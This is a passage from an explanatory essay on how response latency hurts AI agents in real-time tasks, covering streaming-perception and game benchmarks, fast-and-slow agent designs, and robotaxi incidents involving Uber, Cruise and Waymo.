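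Other simulators have also had faults, and Gao and colleagues fixed several before running their tests. In HUGSIM, the program that follows the planned path stopped each calculation after 0.05 seconds of real time, so the same model could drive differently on a busy computer.

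## When the scene changes faster than the model responds

A policy can choose the right action for the scene it observed and still fail if the scene changes before the action takes effect. This can happen even when the input looks just like the training data and the policy uses the right cues. An open-loop test would count the action as correct.

### Latency and action age

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish two delays. Let $t^o$ be the time of the observation, $t^r$ the time at which the model finishes its response, and $t^a$ the time at which the action takes effect. Then

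$$\text{latency: } L=t^r-t^o,\qquad \text{action age: } A=t^a-t^o$$

Action age is at least as long as latency, because a finished response may have to wait before anything acts on it. In one example from the game Snake, the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. The model observed that a left turn was safe but took 824 milliseconds to respond. By then the snake had moved another square down, and the turn ran it into a deadly object. If the observation came at the start of a move, the action age was 1,334 milliseconds, or two full moves. Developers sometimes lengthen action age on purpose, as Uber's did when they made its test car briefly delay hard braking.

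A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3 m in 0.2 seconds. At the braking rate used earlier, 6 m/s², it can just stop for an obstacle 19 m ahead if it brakes at once. With an action age of 0.2 seconds, only 16 m remain when the brakes come on, and the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{15^2-2\times6\times16}$, or about 5.7 m/s.

The information behind an action also gets older while the action is in use. If a model starts on a new observation as soon as it finishes the last one, it replaces its output every $L$ seconds, so the output in use is always based on information between $L$ and $2L$ seconds old. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes this interval in its test of camera-based detectors.

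Delay can even turn good corrections into bad ones. Let $x_t$ again be a car's distance from its intended path, and suppose the policy removes a share $k$ of the deviation it observed $d$ steps ago:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,x_{t-d}$$

With $k=0.7$ and no delay, a deviation of 10 cm shrinks to 3 cm after one step and 0.9 cm after two. At 10 steps a second, an action age of 0.2 seconds makes $d=2$. The policy then keeps correcting a deviation it has already removed, and the car swings 13 cm to the other side, then almost 16 cm back, with each swing larger than the last. A gentler policy with $k=0.3$ would still settle on the path at this delay. The policy is the same with and without the delay, so no test on single frames could detect the problem.

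### Scoring a detector against the present

Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's output with the frame it was computed from, however long the computation took. Researchers in object tracking and robot mapping had already run some tests in real time. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) then introduced a general method for testing any task that works on single frames in real time, and reported the first systematic real-time measurements of object detectors.

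The detector keeps a list of the objects it currently believes are there and updates it whenever it finishes a frame. For each frame of the video, the benchmark takes the latest list available at that moment and compares it with the true positions at that moment. If output $\hat y_j$ is ready at time $s_j$, the score for a video with true positions $y_i$ at times $t_i$ is

$$L_{\text{streaming}}=L\big(\{(y_i,\hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\big),\qquad \varphi(t)=\arg\max_j\,\{s_j: s_j<t\}$$

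Here $\varphi(t)$ picks the most recent finished output, and $L$ can be any ordinary measure. Li and colleagues used AP, applied to boxes instead of pixels, so a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of width $w$ that is shifted sideways by $d$ has an overlap of $(w-d)/(w+d)$. If the required overlap is one half, the box can be off by up to a third of its width. If it is three quarters, the box can be off by only a seventh, which is less than 3 pixels for a distant cyclist 20 pixels wide.

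The test videos show streets in two US cities at 30 frames a second. All the results below come from one graphics processor (GPU), except the last, which Li and colleagues simulated.

| Set-up | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
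| … with better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| … and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| … and larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| … and unlimited GPUs | not applicable | 20.3 |

The accurate detector made no new errors on the frames it processed, but it lost five sixths of its score because its outputs were 21 to 42 frames old. The fast detector kept up with the video but did no better, because it worked on images shrunk to a fifth of their width and found almost no small objects. An intermediate detector scored about twice as high as either.

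The gain from scheduling came from leaving the processor idle until a new frame arrived. The detector takes 57 milliseconds, or 1.7 frame intervals, to process a frame. If it starts on frame 0 at time 0, it finishes at time 1.7, measured in frame intervals. The newest available frame is then frame 1, which is already 0.7 intervals old. Processing it immediately would give a result at 3.4 that is 2.4 intervals out of date. If the detector waits for frame 2 instead, the result comes at 3.7 and is only 1.7 intervals out of date. Waiting delays the result by 10 milliseconds but makes it 23 milliseconds fresher.

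Forecasting helped more. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, estimated each object's velocity from past detections and moved its box to where the object should be by now. This takes under 2 milliseconds and partly makes up for latency, so larger images became worth using even though they took longer to process. Unlimited GPUs helped only modestly, because they let the detector process many frames at once but don't shorten the time each frame takes.

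A forecast that assumes constant velocity is wrong when the velocity changes. If a car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the observation, the error is $\tfrac12\times6\times A^2$ metres, which is 12 cm for an action age $A$ of 0.2 seconds but 3 m for one second. Such a forecast also cannot include a child who steps out from behind a van after the camera took its picture.

The best streaming score remained far below 38.0, but the processor was already old at the time, and detectors have since become much faster. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that a detector that finishes each frame before the next arrives skips no frames and has to handle only a small, fixed delay. The large vision-language models that developers now want to use as agents are far slower than that.

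### The same minigames at different speeds

These models often take more than ten seconds to choose one action, according to Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*. They built 100 minigames that a model plays through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one game, the player must type a code on an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives. They can run each game live, slow it down, or pause it until the model acts. Only the timing changes, so comparing a model's results across these settings separates slowness from a lack of skill.

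The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the highest difficulty, with two settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Clock | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| Slowed 64-fold | 42% | 57% |
| Paused until the model acts | 58% | 75% |

With very high effort, Astra passed 17% of the games at a fourfold slowdown and 48% at sixteenfold. The improvement makes sense because less game time passes during each response. While the model takes ten seconds to respond, a game at normal speed advances ten seconds, but one slowed 64-fold advances only 0.16 seconds, close to the 200 milliseconds that Li and colleagues give as a typical human reaction time. At that slowdown, Astra still passed 18 percentage points fewer games than when they were paused, so some games stay hard for it as long as anything moves.

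Raising reasoning effort from low to very high gained the model 17 points in games that paused while it reasoned, but only one extra game out of 100 in live ones, presumably because the longer wait cancelled out the benefit of better decisions.

Aggarwal and Welleck also made a paused version of each game, with the same goal and controls but no need to act in real time. Astra passed 66% of the paused games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57%, compared with 5% of the live games. Speed matters less for weaker models. Qwen3.8-27B passed 1% of the live games and 2% of the paused ones, so a faster version would still fail nearly all of them. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, improved from 6.0% to 29.8% across all difficulty levels when the games were paused, but it still failed most of them for other reasons. Telling Luna in advance how unfamiliar controls worked also helped. Its pass rate on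 the games that required working out the controls, both live and paused, rose from 11.3% to 16.2%.

When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its pass rate in live games rose from 9% to 31%. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by comparing the screen with a stored picture of the key and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. In another game, a script followed markers on moving gears and timed the release of a clutch. The scripts handled the fast part of each task, and Astra handled the slow part. This approach works only if the model knows in advance what to look for and a short script can recognise it reliably. A rotating key meets these conditions far better than an unexpected object on a road.

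The 9% success rate applies to these games, not to real-time tasks in general. Coding agents built the games and checked them for ways around the time pressure, such as a brake that stops the moving parts, so that developers could remove these workarounds. The games are also hard for people. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, tried 20 of them and passed nine, taking an average of 2.2 minutes per game. Astra took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 per attempt. One person's results on 20 games are only a rough human benchmark, but the comparison of Astra at different speeds doesn't depend on them.

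### A strong slow model against a weaker fast one

Astra's failures in live games could still be partly due to vision, because it has to find moving things in screenshots. RealtimeBench, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, removes this possible cause by giving models a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. Its 180 tasks come from six types of game, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris. While a model computes, the game continues under the model's last action.

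Each attempt gets a score of

$$q=100\min\left(\frac{p}{R},1\right)$$

where $p$ is the furthest progress the model made and $R$ is a target for that type of game, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. A score of 100 means reaching the target, which isn't always the same as winning.

Pan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before it answers, with Jev, a "decision model" that only scores the available choices. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game when the games were paused, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per response. In that time, a snake that moves every 667 milliseconds covers 28 squares. GPT-6.1-sol's score in Snake amounts to one piece of food in ten games.

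| Model | Average latency | Average live score |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

The fastest model in the table did not score highest. StartLux 27B took more than three times as long to respond as JevK5 4B but scored more than twice as high, and several other models with latencies below a second scored under 5. A fast response helps little if the choice is poor, much as the fastest detector was no use on the street videos. All the scores were low, and no model Pan and colleagues tested averaged above 16.62.

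Comparing the two models can't fully isolate the effect of speed, since they differ in many other ways. The stronger evidence is that GPT-6.1-sol scored lower in running games than in paused ones in all six game types, and Jev did in five. Jev's exception was Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes. A late response may do less harm there because the model can plan a series of flaps in advance, but Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

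### New games that wait for the player

Slow models can do very well in unfamiliar games that change only when the player moves. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games of this kind. They come without instructions, so the player has to learn what the controls do and how to win by trial and error.

After the benchmark came out in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By 3 September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. (These may no longer be the top scores. Newer models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, had appeared by late November, according to IT之家's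 *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese news site.)

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in its context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain from these two settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports that compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very steep increase.

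Memory mattered more than reasoning effort here. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter, though speed doesn't count toward the ARC-AGI-3 score.

Astra can therefore work out the rules of a new game, so novelty is unlikely to explain its drop to 9% in live minigames. The gap between 75% and 9% on the same minigames measures the effect of time better than the gap between the two benchmarks, which also differ in their controls and difficulty. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can adapt to a new situation, but very weak evidence that it can do so while the situation keeps changing, as it does in traffic.

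### Running a fast and a slow model together

Faster models will probably solve some of the problem, but on any hardware, a model that reasons for longer will act on older information. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the benefit of slow reasoning while a faster component acts.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AgileThinker, a system that runs two language models side by side. The planning model reasons at length about a snapshot of the game, over several moves if necessary. Shortly before each move is due, the reactive model reads the latest game state and whatever the planning model has written so far, then chooses an action. Because the reactive model can use unfinished reasoning, the system doesn't have to wait for a complete plan.

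In one Snake game, the reactive model alone went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning model alone recognised the trap but was still reasoning about the state from two moves earlier. AgileThinker used the warning in time and turned towards safer food.

Wen and colleagues tested the system in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which consists of Snake, a road-crossing game and a cooperative cooking game. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, so that the results don't depend on the hardware. As the time per move shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive model's score stayed the same at every speed but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88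 to 0.50.

They confirmed the advantage with a real clock:

| Game | Reactive model | Planning model | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crossing | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

However, the games in this test advanced only once every six minutes, because DeepSeek's models took about 0.047 seconds per token and the agents had about 8,000 tokens per move. A car at 15 m/s covers 5.4 km in that time. The test shows that dividing the work helps when reasoning is slow compared with the game, but the same two models would be too slow to drive a car.

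The division of time also needs tuning, because the reactive model must start late enough to use the planning model's latest reasoning but early enough to finish a sensible decision. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in the road-crossing game and 2,000 in the other two. AgileThinker also does more computation than either model alone, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

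### Lessons written between attempts

Pan and colleagues propose TORSI, a method that removes the slow model from live play. GPT-6.1-sol writes instructions for Jev between attempts, and Jev then plays alone. The instructions are short rules tied to things Jev can observe, for example that Mario has to release the jump button before he can jump again.

In each round, Jev plays a set of practice tasks with the games running. The teacher studies the failures, goes back to saved moments in those games and tries other actions with the clock stopped or slowed. It then drafts instructions, which Jev tests at its own speed in a running game. Pan and colleagues adopt the new instructions for a type of game only if they raise Jev's score on separate validation tasks. They keep a third set of tasks for the final test.

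After two rounds, Jev's average test score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. Jev's speed and weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from better decisions. Practice by the teacher and practice by Jev both seem to matter. After one round, instructions based only on failures left the score at 13.08. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, practice by Jev alone gave 13.07, and the two together gave 19.35, although the amount of practice differed between these versions.

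The same instructions also helped models that had no part in writing them. StartLux 4B improved from 12.22 to 25.05, but most of this gain came from one game, Temple, where it rose from 2.04 to 64.51. Its average over the other five games rose only from about 14 to 17. The larger StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse in two games. Scores are noisy because each game has only ten test tasks. Before it was taught anything, Jev scored 3.65 on Temple's validation tasks and 10.86 on its test tasks.

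Like DAgger's program experts, TORSI only works if somebody can go back to a moment before the mistake and try something else. Developers can do this in a game or a simulator. The instructions also cover only the six types of game that the teacher practised, and Pan and colleagues did not test them on a new one.

### Training with the clock running

AgileThinker and TORSI both use models that learned to reason in tasks without a clock. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning in games that kept running while the model reasoned. The games were grid versions of Snake and of Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road.

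The game advances each time the model produces a set number of tokens, $\Delta$. If the model has chosen an action by then, the game carries it out; otherwise, the game advances without one. While the model is still reasoning, its frog may get run over, which lowers the reward, so the model can learn when longer reasoning is worth the risk.

Two further changes made this training work better. In ordinary training, a model receives a new observation only after it acts, so it may spend several moves reasoning about an old one. Schneider and colleagues inserted each new state of the game into the model's input as soon as it occurred, in the middle of its reasoning if necessary. They also started with slow games and gradually made them faster. After $n$ of $N$ training steps, the interval was

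$$\Delta_n=\Delta_{\text{start}}\,\rho^{\lfloor n/\kappa\rfloor},\qquad \rho=\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{\Delta_{\text{start}}}\right)^{\kappa/N}$$

The interval started at 1,600 tokens and changed every $\kappa=40$ steps over 640 training steps. It had to shrink by about a fifth each time to reach 50 tokens at the end.

The results show two ways of failing. The table covers a round trip across the road in Frogger, a task not included in training, with 50 tokens per move.

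| Training | Hit while not acting | Wrong move | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning per move | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Running game, with both changes | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained in games that wait for each move made no wrong moves, but it died every time while it was still reasoning. This is the clearest case here of a capable model failing only because of time. A fixed limit on reasoning made the model act on every move, often badly. At 400 tokens per move, however, the limit did no harm, and the model with the limit completed slightly more trips than the model with the full method (97.2% against 94.6%).

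Schneider and colleagues tested the parts of their training method in Snake by adding them one at a time. On the training tasks, at 50 tokens per move, the average reward was 0.02 after training in games that wait for the model and 0.55 after training in games that keep running. Inserting new observations raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. On a task new to the model, gradually increasing the speed raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60, so most of its benefit at the highest speed did not carry over.

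AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, earning an average of 18% of the possible reward on new tasks. This is weak evidence against combining two models, because Schneider and colleagues built their version from the same small model, after training it in games that wait for each move. They also allowed 50 to 400 tokens per move, while Wen and colleagues had allowed at least 4,000.

The evidence for this kind of training comes from one small model in two grid games with a handful of possible moves, and with time measured in tokens rather than seconds. Developers also need to control how fast the environment runs so they can increase the speed gradually. For a driving policy, they would have to run the slow stages in a simulator, because they cannot slow down traffic on a real road.

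## What robotaxi incidents show about unfamiliar road scenes

Robotaxis record detailed data that investigators can use to find out which part of the software went wrong, although nobody can change one thing at a time on a real road, as researchers can in a simulator. The software typically detects objects, classifies them, predicts how they will move and plans a path around them. Engineers may add fixed rules that limit or override the plan, and in some fleets the car can send a request for help to a remote worker.

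Public documents on robotaxi incidents usually identify the part that failed but seldom explain what happened inside the neural network. An investigator may establish that a car mislabelled a pedestrian but not whether she looked different from the people in the training data. Many of the documents are recall filings, which manufacturers write themselves.

### A pedestrian labelled as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object

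On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

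| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
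| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was roughly 110 m away, which left enough room to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and needed about 33 m to stop under moderate braking of 6 m/s².

The software's errors began with its labels, which it used to predict movement. It gave each vehicle or bicycle a typical goal, such as following its lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's tracking history. Each new label therefore made it treat the woman as an object with no past movement, although she was still walking. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

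The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the correct label might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept the same label for that person long enough.

Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The NTSB found that the system's design didn't account for jaywalkers. A scene can therefore be familiar to people and still be one the software wasn't designed to handle.

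At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her would now have required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, which Uber defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay, which lengthened the action age, because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph, or about 17 m/s.

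The delay probably mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could increase. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, a car that started braking immediately under this limit would still have hit her at about 15 m/s. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. A correct prediction two or three seconds earlier would have helped far more than a faster reaction just before impact.

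The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She spent much of the drive looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

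### A collision misread as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's 86-page root cause analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024), so outsiders can only partly check its findings.

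Exponent found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But it then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further errors. The software failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. It also briefly detected the woman's lower legs, which were visible to a left-side camera until the car stopped, but didn't classify or track her.

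Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side collision, since a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. Here the software mislabeled the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should not have. According to a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

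Before the impact, Cruise's software had done what Uber's could not, and it would have scored well on a test of its perception up to that moment. Few recordings of ordinary driving can include the seconds after a car strikes someone. A lack of such examples may have contributed, but the reported findings don't establish that.

The public record of such incidents also depends on what companies disclose. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when the DMV and Cruise met the next morning. Cruise acknowledged this failure in its statement about the reviews.

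### Waymo and stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. According to a letter NHTSA sent Waymo, the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar cases. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student was still in the road.

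Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses but then moved off too soon. Waymo's explanation, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the path. The explanation does not involve a failure to detect the bus, so the known failure lies in prediction and in the priority given to one rule over another.

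The same features had not caused this behaviour before the update. An update that improves predictions in most scenes can still change what a car does in a rare one, and developers who compare only averages may miss the change.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its chief safety officer then said that the cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the Austin school district told CBS News that it had issued a 20th citation after Waymo announced the fix (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*).

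Another such incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, involved a remote worker. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus.

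The remote worker's answer was wrong. It is less clear why the software needed help, or why it acted on the answer while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Remote help works only if the person looks carefully and can see enough of the scene. Five human drivers there also passed the bus that morning.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

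Neither fact shows whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, but the query came nearly a year after the fix. School was in session for about eight months of that time, so even if the fix cut monthly violations by 70%, more could have occurred after it than before. A lack of citations doesn't prove there were no violations, since someone has to record a violation and pursue it. But the later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete. The January case suggests one reason is that cars can fail in the same kind of scene in more than one way.

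### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop at such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Detection evidently worked, and the planned response was inadequate. Slowing down doesn't help if the car then continues into deep water.

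Waymo's first remedy, in April, was to keep its cars away from roads and weather conditions where flooding was more likely while it worked on a permanent solution. These restrictions did not change how the cars respond to water, and they were apparently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

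Waymo's cars had a longer series of problems in freeway construction zones. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars could enter these zones and drive through them at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" because they failed to recognise the zone. This is the only Waymo recall discussed here in which the company cites a recognition failure, and it is unclear from the wording how often that was the cause.

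The failures came in clusters. Waymo's safety committee reviewed one event from 11 April and five from 19 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). More followed in California in May. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone despite the signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, filed the recall in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, the DMV banned its driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on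 freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

### Directions from police officers

The DMV's decision also cited an incident on 6 November. Highway patrol cars in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

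Later that month, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, lists both on the basis of press reports. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem, but one of those reports said that an update for the junction problem was already in use.

The public accounts don't establish which part of the software failed in these cases. The car on the freeway may have failed to identify the patrol cars, identified them but misinterpreted what they were doing, or interpreted the scene correctly but planned badly.

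Such scenes are difficult even for software with excellent vision. When an officer waves drivers through a red light, a small part of the image reverses what the car should do. A driving policy could learn the shortcut of following only the light, but there is no public evidence that Waymo's software did.

### Whether repairs carry over to other scenes

After the Tempe crash, Uber simulated the same circumstances with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Cruise likewise said that its updated cars would have stayed still on 2 October. These claims are plausible, but they concern the scenes that prompted the repairs. Success on those scenes is a bit like accuracy on training examples, so it is weak evidence that the software will handle the next unfamiliar scene.

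Some software fixes should help in more situations than others. Uber's new software kept an object's tracking history even when its label changed. In principle, this helps with anything the software can't classify consistently, such as a person in an unusual costume or a sofa sliding off a lorry. Uber also changed the software to account for jaywalking, which helps only with pedestrians.

Waymo's narrow repair for school buses stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Five months later, Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones, and the company again gave a wrong priority as one possible cause. If the bus repair had made the software better in general at judging when not to proceed, it might have helped on the freeway too, though the two faults may have had little in common in the code.

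The evidence is stronger that repairs failed within one kind of scene, the construction zone. According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the November freeway incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action following similar incidents in May. Construction zones differ in how cones, signs, lorries and workers are arranged. A network trained on more of them may still misjudge a new arrangement, just as networks trained on strange views of 30 objects still failed on other objects from the same categories.

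Restricting where the cars drive changes $P_{\text{use}}$ instead of the model, so the cars meet fewer of the inputs they handle badly. Developers can do this when the hazard is predictable. Rain forecasts give some warning of floods, and road authorities plan most lane closures, but there is no advance notice of an officer stepping into a junction.

This evidence is biased because all of it comes from failures. If a repair had also prevented mistakes in other kinds of scene, those successes would have produced no recall or news report. The public record doesn't include how many closed lanes Waymo's cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The incidents therefore support only the modest conclusion that companies can't assume a repair for one kind of scene will work in others.

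### Crash rates against human drivers

On average, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less than human drivers. In late 2025, the company claimed that in the cities where it operates, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026, its figure for serious injuries was 95%, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter gives a figure of 82% for all crashes with injuries.

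Waymo computed these numbers itself. NPR reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data for a different comparison and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. The number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but only because the company put more cars on the road. (That analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't test the comparison with people.)

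Comparisons with human drivers are imprecise because human crash rates vary with the type of road and the time of day, and people don't report every minor bump. But these factors would need to have a very large effect to explain a 90% difference, so the advantage is probably real for the driving Waymo has mostly done. That driving included few public freeway rides before November 2025, when the company began offering them in California, so the figures from late 2025 are weak evidence about freeway construction zones.

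A good crash rate can coexist with bad performance in rare scenes because, like benchmark accuracy, it gives them little weight. If scenes of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the miles driven and have a crash rate of $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$r=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

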